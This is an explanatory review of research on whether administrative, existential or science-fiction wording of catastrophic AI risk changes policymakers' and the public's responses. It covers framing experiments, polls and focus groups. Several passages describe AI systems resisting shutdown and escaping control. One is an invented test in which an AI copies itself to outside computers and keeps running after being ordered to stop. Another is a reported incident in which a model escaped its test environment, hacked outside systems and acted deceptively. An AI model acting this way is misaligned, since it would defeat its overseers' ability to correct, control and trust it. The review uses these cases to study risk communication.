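# Does describing catastrophic AI risk in administrative language change how policymakers respond?

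## What is administrative language about catastrophic AI risk, and why might it matter?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes mass death, vast damage or an irreversible loss of human control. Scientists, company executives and campaigners have warned governments about it in very different words. Some compare the danger to a film about killer robots, and others say outright that AI could kill everyone. Others use administrative language, the ordinary vocabulary of government departments, and write about thresholds, audits, incident reports and the official who "owns" a risk.

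Supporters of administrative language hope that legislators who would dismiss a prediction of catastrophe will agree to an audit. Critics worry that legislators who read about audits will conclude that nobody expects a disaster. Both could be right. No study appears to have tested this by sending policymakers the same warning of an AI catastrophe in randomly varied wording and recording what they think and do. The available evidence addresses other questions, some of them only loosely related to this one.

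The model of existential language, the blunt alternative to administrative language, is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. It said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement was deliberately blunt. The preamble to the center's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the organisers hoped a short statement would remove this obstacle.

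### Same facts in other words, or other facts

A frame is a choice of words or emphasis that makes some features of an issue more prominent than others. Scholars have proposed many competing definitions, but *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) argues that no single good one exists, partly because some researchers use "frame" for a structure in the mind and others for a feature of a message. Here it means a feature of a message, because the question is about wording.

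Message frames come in two kinds. An equivalence frame restates a fact in logically identical terms, such as describing a 1 percent chance that people lose control of an AI system as a 99 percent chance that they keep it. An emphasis frame highlights one aspect of an issue, so one reader might learn about the deaths and another about the cost of preventing them. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) reports that about nine in ten frames in political framing experiments are emphasis frames. The experimenters therefore mostly changed what people learned about an issue as well as its wording, which is a reason to be careful about claiming that framing research proves the power of wording.

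Even logically equivalent descriptions can convey different information. Brugman gives the example of a policy that two-thirds of voters support and one-third do not. Either number implies the other, but a speaker who chooses to mention the supporters has probably hinted at which side she is on. Flusberg and colleagues take a similar view of framing in general, that people respond sensibly to messages that carry different information. A minister who reads a memo about AI risk written in terms of audit intervals may reasonably infer from that language that its author thinks audits can handle the problem. If she then worries less, nobody has tricked her, but her inference may be wrong.

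### One scenario in three wordings

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. In a test, an AI system copied itself to outside computers and kept running after its operators ordered it to stop. Specialists put at 1 percent the chance that, within ten years, a more capable system escapes human control for good and kills everyone. The writer wants a law that requires outside testing before release and prompt reports of any resistance to shutdown. As science fiction, the warning might run:

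> Anyone who has seen *The Terminator* knows how this story begins. In a test last spring, an AI system copied itself to outside computers and kept running after its operators ordered it to stop. Specialists see a 1 percent chance that within ten years a more capable machine will permanently lock humans out of the controls and kill every one of them, as in the film. The law should require outside testing of such systems before release, and a report within 72 hours of any resistance to shutdown.

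In existential language:

> AI could kill every person on Earth. In a test last spring, an AI system copied itself to outside computers and kept running after its operators ordered it to stop. Specialists estimate a 1 percent chance that within ten years a more capable system permanently escapes human control and drives humanity to extinction. The law should require outside testing of such systems before release and a report within 72 hours if one resists shutdown.

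And in administrative language:

> In a control failure during testing last spring, an AI system copied itself to outside computers and kept running after its operators ordered it to stop. For a more capable system, specialists assess the ten-year probability of an irrecoverable control failure, with total loss of human life, at 1 percent. The law should require outside testing of such systems before release, and a report within 72 hours of any resistance to shutdown.

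| | Science fiction | Existential language | Administrative language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | A film | The death of everyone | An incident in a test |
| Name for the catastrophe | The end of the film | Extinction | Irrecoverable control failure |
| Place of the deaths | End of the forecast | First sentence, then the forecast | A phrase inside the forecast |
| Writer a reader might imagine | A storyteller | An alarmed scientist | An inspector |
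| Test result, probability, request | Same | Same | Same |

The three texts share every fact but differ in emphasis, because of the order of the information as much as the choice of nouns. The existential version puts the deaths first and mentions them twice, while the administrative note puts them between two commas. An experimenter could put the deaths in the same position in each version, but no administrator would write the resulting administrative note.

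Outside an experiment the problem is worse, because a real official may leave out "total loss of human life" altogether. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) mapped which terms appear near one another in AI policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. In the EU texts, the terms closest to "safety" included health, security and the internal market. In the American texts they included robustness, reliability and risk mitigation, and in the Chinese texts, stability and testing. Neither mass death nor loss of control was among the five closest terms in any of the three. The study covered AI policy in general, so frequent mentions of extinction would be surprising. But officials translate catastrophic warnings into this vocabulary, and they change the facts if they leave out the catastrophe.

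Their maps also show that administrative language differs between jurisdictions, so a note that looks routine in Brussels may look unfamiliar in Washington. Guo and Zhang scored each term by its links to well-connected terms, a measure called eigenvector centrality. The top EU terms were "conformity assessment", the check that a product meets legal requirements, and "notified body", an organisation that carries out such checks. The top American terms were sectors, such as education, employment and finance. The top Chinese terms concerned generated content and its labelling.

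### Why a message about present harms is a different treatment

The comparison often includes another kind of warning, that AI chatbots are harming children and so the law should require outside testing before release. This warning makes the same policy request but isn't about catastrophe. The victims are different, the harm is already happening, and sceptics can check the evidence. Legislators might therefore respond better to it for reasons other than administrative wording. They may care more about children than about a remote scenario, find the evidence stronger, or expect voters to reward them.

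A message's subject and its vocabulary can vary independently. A campaigner can write about injured children, or about extinction, in the language of outrage or of adverse-event reports, so a message about present harm is not necessarily administrative. A study that changes subject and vocabulary at once cannot separate their effects.

People distinguish extinction risk from AI's current harms well enough when they argue about priorities. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that a focus on extinction in the distant future may keep societies from addressing the disruption that AI causes today. The Center for AI Safety asked for attention to both, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, listed malicious use and misinformation among the immediate risks and the threat to human existence as a further one. People tend to blur the distinction when they discuss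 persuasion. Many of the studies they cite gave one group a text about extinction and another a text about jobs, bias or some other current harm. Such a study can help a campaigner choose a topic, but not decide whether to write "extinction" or "irrecoverable control failure" about the same event.

### Emergency measures or routine oversight

Securitisation theory offers one reason to expect the vocabulary to matter to governments. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, a speaker with some standing presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something the audience values. If the audience accepts this, the speaker gains permission to take extraordinary measures, such as secrecy or bypassing ordinary procedure, whether or not the threat is real. Without that acceptance, the speaker has only attempted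 securitisation.

Applied to AI, the theory predicts that existential language should open the way to emergency powers if policymakers believe it. It does not predict which threat they will see. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) point out that a speaker can present AI as a threat to humanity or to one nation, and that the two framings can push policy in opposite directions. They cite the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and in 2024 recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence. Campaigners who teach officials to think of AI in terms of survival therefore have limited control over whether those officials focus on humanity's survival or their own nation's.

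Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, proposed that talk of risk follows a different logic from talk of threats. A threat causes harm directly, whereas a risk lies in the conditions that make harm possible. Governments cannot simply defeat these conditions, so they have to manage them over time. Riskification, the act of turning an issue into such a risk, therefore promotes long-term precautionary governance. Corry developed the idea by rereading work on climate change, and was arguing against writers who held that risk talk merely extends emergency politics to hypothetical dangers and makes it permanent. If Corry's logic applies to AI, administrative language will lead to inspections, safety margins and reporting duties that remain in place after the initial alarm fades.

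These predictions concern the kind of response more than its size, which makes them harder to test. Counting bills, for example, would not distinguish a six-month ban from a permanent inspectorate.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who adapt a scheme by Mark Rhinard and colleagues, contrast both logics with normal politics, in which officials weigh a problem against other priorities. Much administrative language may belong to this third category, which neither prediction covers. Reporting duties are standard in the aviation and drug industries, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the reporting rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI could be justified without talk of survival. They doubt that the same is true of a regime in which government registers, monitors and controls every AI system above some level of capability. If they are right, administrative language may be enough to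 secure an incident-reporting rule but not the strongest controls.

That remains a conjecture, since the two researchers coded the language of 25 texts and did not measure anyone's response to them. Their counts show why the question will be hard to settle from the historical record. Passages coded as "regulation" made up about 20 percent of all codings in Biden's order, against about 3 percent in a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. For "militarization", the figures were under 2 percent in the order and nearly 11 percent in the report. A national security commission writes about adversaries because that is its job. When regulatory language comes before regulation, the institution's mandate may well explain both.

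Real texts also mix these categories. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the 2023 extinction statement as threat-based because it goes beyond conventional risk management. This seems too quick. The statement begins with "mitigating the risk", a phrase any compliance officer might write, and it doesn't request emergency powers or any other measure. Nearly all the alarm comes from the word "extinction". Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of scientific meetings, as risk-based, although one of these includes a warning of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity". In May 2026 the Australian Treasury (2026) published a lecture on its ministerial website that openly discusses human extinction, from AI among other causes, in the economic language of externalities and global public goods.

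### What happens to a danger that becomes a risk

Parra-Orlandoni (2026), in *On Danger, Risk, and the Space Between*, applies the ideas of Mary Douglas and Robert Castel to the AI debate. Douglas, an anthropologist, argued that societies select which dangers matter largely through moral and political questions about blame and accountability. Castel, a sociologist, examined how modern institutions break a danger down into abstract factors that they can detect, measure and manage. This process removes the question of blame, so an official can discuss a failure rate without asking whose fault it is.

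AI organisations now use both alarming and administrative language about risk. In Parra-Orlandoni's phrase, "danger is invoked and risk is administered". In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that misaligned systems could cause "catastrophic damage", and six days later the company announced that it was embedding outside evaluators to test its models and safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute writes about an irreversible loss of control and tracks the capabilities that might precede one.

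Parra-Orlandoni doubts that warnings about the worst AI outcomes can be converted into administrative language. These outcomes are hard to capture in a clean metric because they are diffuse and irreversible, and no single actor would be to blame. People who see a moral limit will not accept a threshold as an answer, and people trained in risk management hear a warning about civilisation as prophecy. The essay's best example is from 2005, when the economist Raghuram Rajan told central bankers that financial innovation had made a "catastrophic meltdown" somewhat more likely. This was careful risk analysis, but in Parra-Orlandoni's reading the audience heard only the alarming phrase. That may be right, but Rajan was also telling successful people, in the middle of a boom, that their success was dangerous, and a milder phrase might not have persuaded them either.

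The same case also counts against administrative language. Before 2008, banks were fluent in the language of capital ratios, stress tests, and risk ownership, but each firm's models covered only its own balance sheet. The largest risk grew in the connections between firms, which no regulator was responsible for monitoring.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make a related criticism of AI companies and safety organisations. They accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", meaning that developers replace established safety methods and terms with ill-defined ones. A risk threshold, for example, expresses how much risk a society will tolerate, and the cautious practice of setting one grew out of the first risk analyses of nuclear systems during the Cold War. On this view, a policymaker who trusts the word "threshold" because of its record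 in nuclear engineering may be trusting something much looser, so administrative wording could win support through a reputation earned in another field.

### Uptake and perceived urgency

Wording could affect two outcomes, which people often conflate when they argue about it. Uptake is what policymakers do after receiving a message, such as opening it, attending a briefing, signing a statement, sponsoring a bill or passing a law. Perceived urgency is how soon and how strongly they think someone must act on the risk.

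Concern about AI risk and support for a bill can move in opposite directions. A legislator reads the administrative note, sees something that resembles aviation law, and agrees to sponsor the bill because she risks little by doing so, but she ranks AI below road repairs. Her colleague reads that everyone could die and is frightened, but does nothing because he cannot see which bill would help or fears that newspapers will mock him. The note's success depends on how much the bill requires and whether a sponsor who was never frightened will defend it once companies object, so a campaigner cannot judge it by counting sponsors alone. Statutes that define catastrophe by the number of deaths or amount of damage raise this worry about support without concern in practice, and psychologists' experiments on euphemism are relevant to the mechanism behind it.

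To attribute a difference in responses to the wording, researchers need to assign readers to versions at random. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in party, expertise and prior worry, so any difference in their answers beyond what chance would produce comes from the text. Without it, campaigners might send technical notes to committee staff and blunt letters to known sympathisers, and the replies would then reflect the recipients as much as the wording.

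An effect size expresses how large the difference is. For ratings, researchers commonly divide the gap between the two group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

If one group rates the urgency of AI risk at 60 out of 100, the other rates it at 55, and the standard deviation is 25, then d is 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For actions, a difference in percentage points is easier to understand. If 6 offices in 100 accept a briefing where 4 did before, the difference is 2 percentage points.

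General research on framing gives a rough idea of what to expect. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing. It found medium-sized effects on citizens' attitudes and emotions, negligible effects on behaviour, and only small effects in more realistic studies where people met competing frames, as legislators normally do. Applying these results to officials and AI takes a leap, because the experiments studied citizens and other political issues, and a legislator's vote is a different kind of act from most things that experimenters can observe in the public. But if the pattern did carry over, wording would shift a policymaker's sense of urgency more easily than her actions. Administrative language would then be more likely to cause the loss of urgency its critics fear than the gain in uptake its supporters hope for.

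## How does the public respond to different descriptions of AI risk?

Researchers have mostly tested warnings about AI on ordinary citizens recruited from online panels. Some of these experiments are large and careful, but few change the wording of a warning while keeping its subject fixed, and none compares administrative with existential language. They provide better evidence of how closely concern about AI and support for regulating it rise and fall together.

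### Headlines about extinction

Richards and colleagues, among others, complain that talk of extinction distracts from AI's current harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this complaint on 10,800 people. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain. Participants in each treatment group read five headlines with short lead texts about one topic: existential threats, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines.

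The existential headlines raised concern about existential risk. On a five-point scale, they increased people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such harm by 0.28 points in the February experiment and 0.25 points in the June one. The June experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was 0.31 points and was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Concern about immediate harms did not reliably fall. In May the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of those harms by 0.42 points out of ten, just short of significance after correction, but there was no such drop in the larger June experiment.

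In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that respondents are "much more worried about present risks". They rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, but expected the impact of the two to be about equally large if they occurred. Someone who regards extinction as unlikely but extremely bad could give similar answers.

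These results don't show whether the headlines changed anyone's support for a policy. Hoes and Gilardi asked about a petition for responsible AI development and, in May, about AI governance, but in their article they analyse only capability, likelihood and impact. A participant could have finished the experiment more convinced that AI might cause a catastrophe, just as worried about deepfakes, and no more supportive of a licensing law. Even if people can worry about both kinds of risk at once, talk of catastrophe could still distract governments from present harms, because a committee has a fixed number of hearing days.

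Another experiment from 2024 did measure policy support. About 3,000 Americans read a short definition of AI, and some also read a mock news article of roughly 400 words about either its benefits or its risks, such as lost jobs, surveillance and worse schooling. On seven-point scales, the article about risks lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points compared with the control group, but raised the perceived importance of federal regulation by only 0.21 points. The article about benefits did not reduce the demand for regulation. Perhaps many participants already wanted regulation, so their ratings had little room to rise. Either way, a message can change what people think of AI much more than what they want the government to do.

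### The same content in different words

Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite all their headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in the answers would come from content. A test of administrative language must instead keep the content the same and vary the style. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) came fairly close in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They studied anthropomorphic language, which attributes human characteristics to machines, and their final sample contained 815 Americans.

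Four groups read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation about either large language models (the systems behind chatbots) or recommendation systems. For each technology, the researchers wrote one version in humanlike terms and another with the same substance in plain terms. For example, they wrote in the humanlike version that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the plain version that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about the loss of human control, the value of safety testing, responsibility for harm, the replacement of workers and AI's overall effect on society. The version they read made little or no difference to their answers. The researchers judged this using Bayes factors, which measure how strongly the data favour one hypothesis over another.

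A fifth group of 97 people read excerpts from three articles on the dangers of AI, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Their views shifted substantially, so the questionnaire could detect a change of mind within a single session. But the alarming articles differed from the neutral packets in subject, argument and tone, so the shift can't be attributed to vocabulary.

If this result generalised, advocates of administrative language and their critics would both be overestimating the power of words. But the test was narrow.

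Avoiding humanlike verbs is different from using administrative nouns, and neither version contained a warning that drier prose could have softened. In contrast, a German experiment with 862 participants found that machine-like wording in a news-style article modestly raised trust in AI. If dry vocabulary makes AI seem more trustworthy, it could lower concern, as critics of administrative language fear, though trust in a product and fear of a catastrophe are different attitudes. There seems to be no comparable experiment on the word "superintelligence".

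### The case for leaving extinction out

Some campaigners have concluded that they should stop talking to the public about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case for this. Two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which commissions research on public attitudes to AI. The paper openly advocates campaigning on jobs and children, then turning the resulting pressure into laws that also guard against catastrophe.

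Their main evidence is a test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The researchers wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They used maximum difference scaling, a polling method in which people choose between messages instead of rating them one at a time. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly drawn messages. A score of zero means that people picked a message as most compelling about as often as they picked it as least compelling.

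Messages about jobs scored highest. Those about children also did well, and more consistently than any other theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and those about existential risk came last overall. They came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the abstract overstates the result when it calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

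The ranking does not show that extinction messages fail, because people had to reject one message in every set, and a message could move many of them and still finish last. Nobody in the test read an extinction warning on its own, and the researchers did not observe whether anyone signed a petition. The themes also cover different subjects, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of wording. Within each theme, the messages used different tactics, such as stressing a risk, citing a consensus or telling a story. The theme mattered more than the tactic, which hints that wording matters less than subject. With only three messages per theme, the evidence is weak, but it agrees with what Hou and colleagues found.

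Trippenbach and colleagues use terror management theory to partly explain why describing AI risk in terms of extinction performed poorly. According to this theory, reminders of death cause anxiety, and people defend themselves by clinging to their existing worldview and dismissing the reminder. The researchers acknowledge that they are inferring this from other fields and have no direct experimental evidence about AI.

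The explanation does not fit the other evidence well. Existential headlines raised concern in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, and alarming articles shifted views in Hou and colleagues' experiment. It also does not fit the authors' own material, in which people did not turn away from other reminders of death. They report that internet searches for "AI suicide" surged in August 2025 after news coverage of a 16-year-old's death, and they regard such stories as exceptionally powerful. Focus group participants brought up similar deaths when they discussed children and AI.

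The same paper's second explanation seems better. People engage more easily with information they can connect to their own lives, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. A parent can imagine losing a child to a chatbot's influence much more easily than a machine takeover. If that is the obstacle, campaigners could try to make the catastrophe easier to imagine before they stop mentioning it.

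### Fear and a remedy

A message can also frighten people and leave them with nothing to do. In the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992, people who meet a frightening message first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems trivial, they stop paying attention. If it seems serious, they consider whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out. People who believe both try to control the danger by acting. People who doubt either try to control their fear instead, by denying the danger, avoiding the subject or resenting whoever raised it. A legislator who believes that everyone could die but cannot see which bill would help is in this second group.

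An experiment with 1,200 Americans, conducted for a master's dissertation at Oxford, gives the model some support. Participants read one of three articles, or none if they were in the control group. All three explained that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or because people lost control of them. One article focused on the risks, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

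The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Nine percent of its readers rated existential risk from AI as extremely high on a seven-point scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. Readers of each of the three articles were more supportive than the control group of a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant, so the data do not show that the hopeful article increased support more than the other two.

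Readers who felt more fear supported regulation more. The hopeful article produced less fear, but it seems to have made up for this because its readers found it more credible and were more confident that regulation would work. This is roughly what the model predicts. But the experiment did not randomly assign confidence in regulation, and people who already favoured an agency may have been readier to say that it would succeed. The author also cautioned that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

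The frightening article produced the most support for a six-month pause in some AI development, while the article that expressed confidence in solutions produced the most support for a permanent agency. This is roughly what one would expect from Corry's distinction between threats and risks, but a single experiment with one article per tone is a weak test of it.

Warnings in administrative language nearly always come with a remedy, such as an audit or a reporting rule, which may explain some of their appeal. But a campaigner can attach the same remedy to a warning of extinction. Under the model, administrative language would then have an advantage only if the words themselves made the remedy seem more workable. It could also have a disadvantage, because a reader who sees no serious threat has little reason to consider the remedy.

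*Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI* (Kendall-Taylor, 2026) argues that apocalyptic and utopian talk about AI both make the future sound inevitable, and so make regulation sound pointless. Kendall-Taylor, who heads the FrameWorks Institute, which has studied since 2022 how Americans think about AI, also objects to senators who lament that Congress cannot keep up with the technology. Kendall-Taylor wants advocates to stress that people make these products and that lawmakers can control them.

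Kendall-Taylor's advice is sensible and agrees with Witte's model, but the article offers no data for it. Newer evidence also casts some doubt on Kendall-Taylor's view that humanlike descriptions of AI lead people to think about punishing rogue agents when they should be thinking about regulating companies. Hou and colleagues asked participants to rank the responsibility of the user, the developer and the AI system for various harms, and humanlike wording made no substantial difference. They did not ask which solutions people preferred, so Kendall-Taylor could still be right about those.

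### Specific safeguards and a real incident

Focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggest that people can support AI safeguards without fearing catastrophe. The research firm Engagious ran dial tests with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who registered their reactions while listening to a script. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), participants in the July round supported six policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. The safeguards in the firm's recommended script include government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch".

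Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures than to the idea of "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. This complicates the case for administrative language, which is both specific and bureaucratic. A conservative audience might like a rule that companies must report an AI system that resists shutdown, but not a "comprehensive compliance framework" containing the same rule. Some liberals worried instead that companies would flout the rules or that the government would enforce them badly.

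The July script was much less successful at making catastrophe seem plausible. Its warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. For the August round, Engagious replaced these warnings with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked outside systems and acted deceptively. The firm reports a sizable persuasive effect. Participants who heard the new script no longer regarded the future dangers as implausible fearmongering, and many were horrified.

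Because an incident is a fact, this change altered the evidence as well as the wording. Engagious also rewrote other parts of the script between the rounds, did not randomly assign people to the two versions, and gives no participant numbers, which limits the comparison. Still, the finding suggests that a plain account of something that has already happened may be the most persuasive part of a catastrophic warning. A letter about extinction can include such an account as easily as an incident report can.

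Polls support the claim that safeguards are popular. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely American voters, conducted in June, before the dial tests. Voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 8. 86 percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 84 percent agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it.

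The institute also compared eight questions about federal oversight and found support between 59 and 78 percent, which it presents as evidence that support survives changes in framing. A majority did support oversight on every question, but the questions described different policies, from national-security testing to formal review before release, and only some offered an alternative. The 19-point range therefore does not isolate the effect of wording.

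In one pair of questions, 57 percent of voters chose to ban local data centres when the alternative was to allow them with no AI-specific rules, compared with 38 percent when the alternative was to allow them with safeguards. The ban was worded identically in both questions, so the drop came from the change in the alternative. Legislators' reactions to a proposal may also depend heavily on which other proposals they are considering.

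The poll's description of mandatory standards named the dangers they should prevent, including bioweapons and AI that evades human control. Most voters approved of the standards, which shows that an administrative remedy can win majority support even when its description explicitly mentions catastrophe. Because the poll had no version without that mention, it cannot show whether the mention raised or lowered support.

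### Bringing a distant danger closer

People can approve of a safeguard in a survey without feeling that the danger concerns them, and researchers have tried to change that feeling directly. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives after a policy failure. The system asks about a person's circumstances, drafts an opening, and suggests continuations while the person writes. Neither of the two experiments was about AI risk. One, with 1,007 participants, used a story about a long wait for a specialist after cuts to science funding. The other, with 894 participants, used a story about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted daily life.

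The researchers compared the personal stories with an expert-written story on the same issue, and with using the system to write about an unrelated topic, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives effect sizes in standard deviations.

| Topic and comparison | Feeling that the risk is close | Support for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding, against the expert story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
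| Satellite security, against the expert story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite security, against unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

Personal stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but policy support rose clearly for satellites and barely for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the issue is less polarising. However, they also measured attitudes differently in the two experiments, which may explain some of the difference.

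These results weaken the argument that catastrophic AI risk is too abstract for the public. Few people have lived through a satellite attack, yet several minutes of writing made one feel relevant to people's lives. The results also suggest that administrative language has a drawback largely unrelated to fear, because a phrase like "irrecoverable control failure" gives readers little to picture happening to their own families. But making a danger feel closer does not automatically produce support for a policy, as the science funding results show.

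A blunt warning can also have an effect in person. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Trippenbach and colleagues had used that title as an example of a message likely to make people defensive. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before the talk and again after the moderated conversation and questions that followed it. They matched the before and after answers of 89 of the roughly 180 people who attended.

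The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent. This overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median could only move in jumps. The average rose by about 6 percentage points, and 61 percent of people gave the same answer both times. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 percent, and strong agreement from 73 to 85 percent.

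Most of these people were worried before Soares spoke, since they had chosen to attend an evening talk with that title. By comparison, the median answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5 percent. There was no control group, Soares was one of the two authors, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with him. The event shows that a blunt message need not repel a willing audience, but it provides very little evidence about how an unwilling listener would respond, such as a legislator whose staff scheduled the meeting.

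### From the public to officials

Familiarity with an issue is the best clue in these studies to how officials would respond. At Harvard, 60 percent of people who knew a little about the arguments raised their estimates of the risk, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them. In the science funding experiment, personal stories increased policy support among people who knew little about the issue and had almost no effect on the rest. The pattern was weaker for satellites. If it holds for AI, a technology committee member who has had many briefings should respond less to a new description than a panel of citizens does, while a newly elected state legislator might respond about as much as the citizens.

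Officials also learn from public opinion. A legislator who privately doubts that AI could kill everyone can read that 84 percent of voters want Congress to address the loss of control, and decide that an oversight bill is safe to support. The legislator may still not see the bill as urgent. In a June 2025 Seismic Foundation survey of five countries, people ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public cares little about an issue, lobbying and the preferences of elites decide what happens to it. AI has become more prominent since then, and in the June 2026 poll 74 percent of voters expected it to become more important politically.

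But voters in a survey do not have to draft the bill, find money for inspectors or justify it to an AI company with offices in their district. Their answers are a reasonable guide to what officials can support without losing votes, but they poorly predict how officials will react when they read a warning themselves.

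## Does science fiction help or discredit a warning about AI?

Officials who read a warning about AI may well think of a film, even if the writer doesn't mention one. This might help them imagine the danger, since few people have dealt with a machine that resists its operators but most have seen one on screen. It might also give them a respectable reason to stop reading, because a danger that resembles a film plot can seem too far-fetched to legislate against.

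Both claims have some merit. The political scientists J. Furman Daniel III and Paul Musgrave, quoted on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2018), reject the idea that audiences discard fiction and retain facts. They argue that people turn stories into "synthetic experiences" that affect how they understand the world and act in politics. In one experiment, people who watched a feature film with a humanoid robot in a main role understood such robots more clearly afterwards than people who watched a different film.

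Warnings about AI are compared to science fiction often enough that campaigners prepare for it. The *Meeting Cheat Sheet*, an aid for people who lobby legislators about AI, lists "Sounds like science fiction" first among the objections to expect. *Beyond Apocalyptic Shorthand and Motivational Tools* argues that political scientists also treat science fiction as a sign of illogic and apocalyptic calamity.

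### Experiments with labels and stories

The most direct test concerns autonomous weapons, which can choose their own targets. Activists who want a treaty against these weapons call them "killer robots", and opponents accuse the activists of scaremongering with pop culture. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this in a 2018 *International Studies Quarterly* article, which they summarised on the politics site Good Authority.

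In a survey experiment with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, some people read about "autonomous weapons" and others about "killer robots". Half said which science-fiction films and series they had seen and then gave their views on the weapons, while the other half answered in the reverse order. Neither the label nor the reminder of science fiction made a significant difference overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had answered the science-fiction questions first.

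Young and Carpenter could not control how much science fiction people had consumed over their lives, so the fans' greater opposition may come from whatever made them fans. They did vary the order of the questions, so the reminder may have affected the fans, but an effect that appears in only one subgroup is weaker evidence than an overall one.

Carpenter described the wordings in more detail in an earlier analysis on the blog Duck of Minerva. One question used dry military jargon for 500 people and "lethal robots" for another 500, and their answers differed by no more than the margin of error. This is the closest any experiment on the public has come to comparing bureaucratic and cinematic words for the same thing. Contrary to what the campaign's critics had alleged, the label did not frighten people. It also did not trivialise the issue, as one reader of the blog had feared it would, although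 an average could conceal some people who were alarmed and others who were amused. The label does seem to have attracted journalists, so an image can draw attention to an issue even if it doesn't change people's opinions.

The test is a limited guide to AI catastrophe because most Americans already opposed these weapons, nearly 40 percent of them strongly, and "killer" describes a weapon fairly literally. The purpose people read about mattered more. Michael Horowitz, replying to Carpenter on Duck of Minerva (2016), reported that public support rose when the weapons were presented as more necessary.

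A whole story can have more effect than a label. In *The narrative of policy change*, Page, Ruebeck and Walsh (2023) ran an online experiment with about 6,000 Americans who believed that people cause climate change but did not know that the government had recently made substantial progress on it. Some watched a video about the Inflation Reduction Act, the large climate law of August 2022. Others watched that video and then a five-minute cartoon about a young woman whose dog dies in a heatwave and who recruits thousands of people for a march that contributes to a climate bill. A control group saw only background on emissions and targets.

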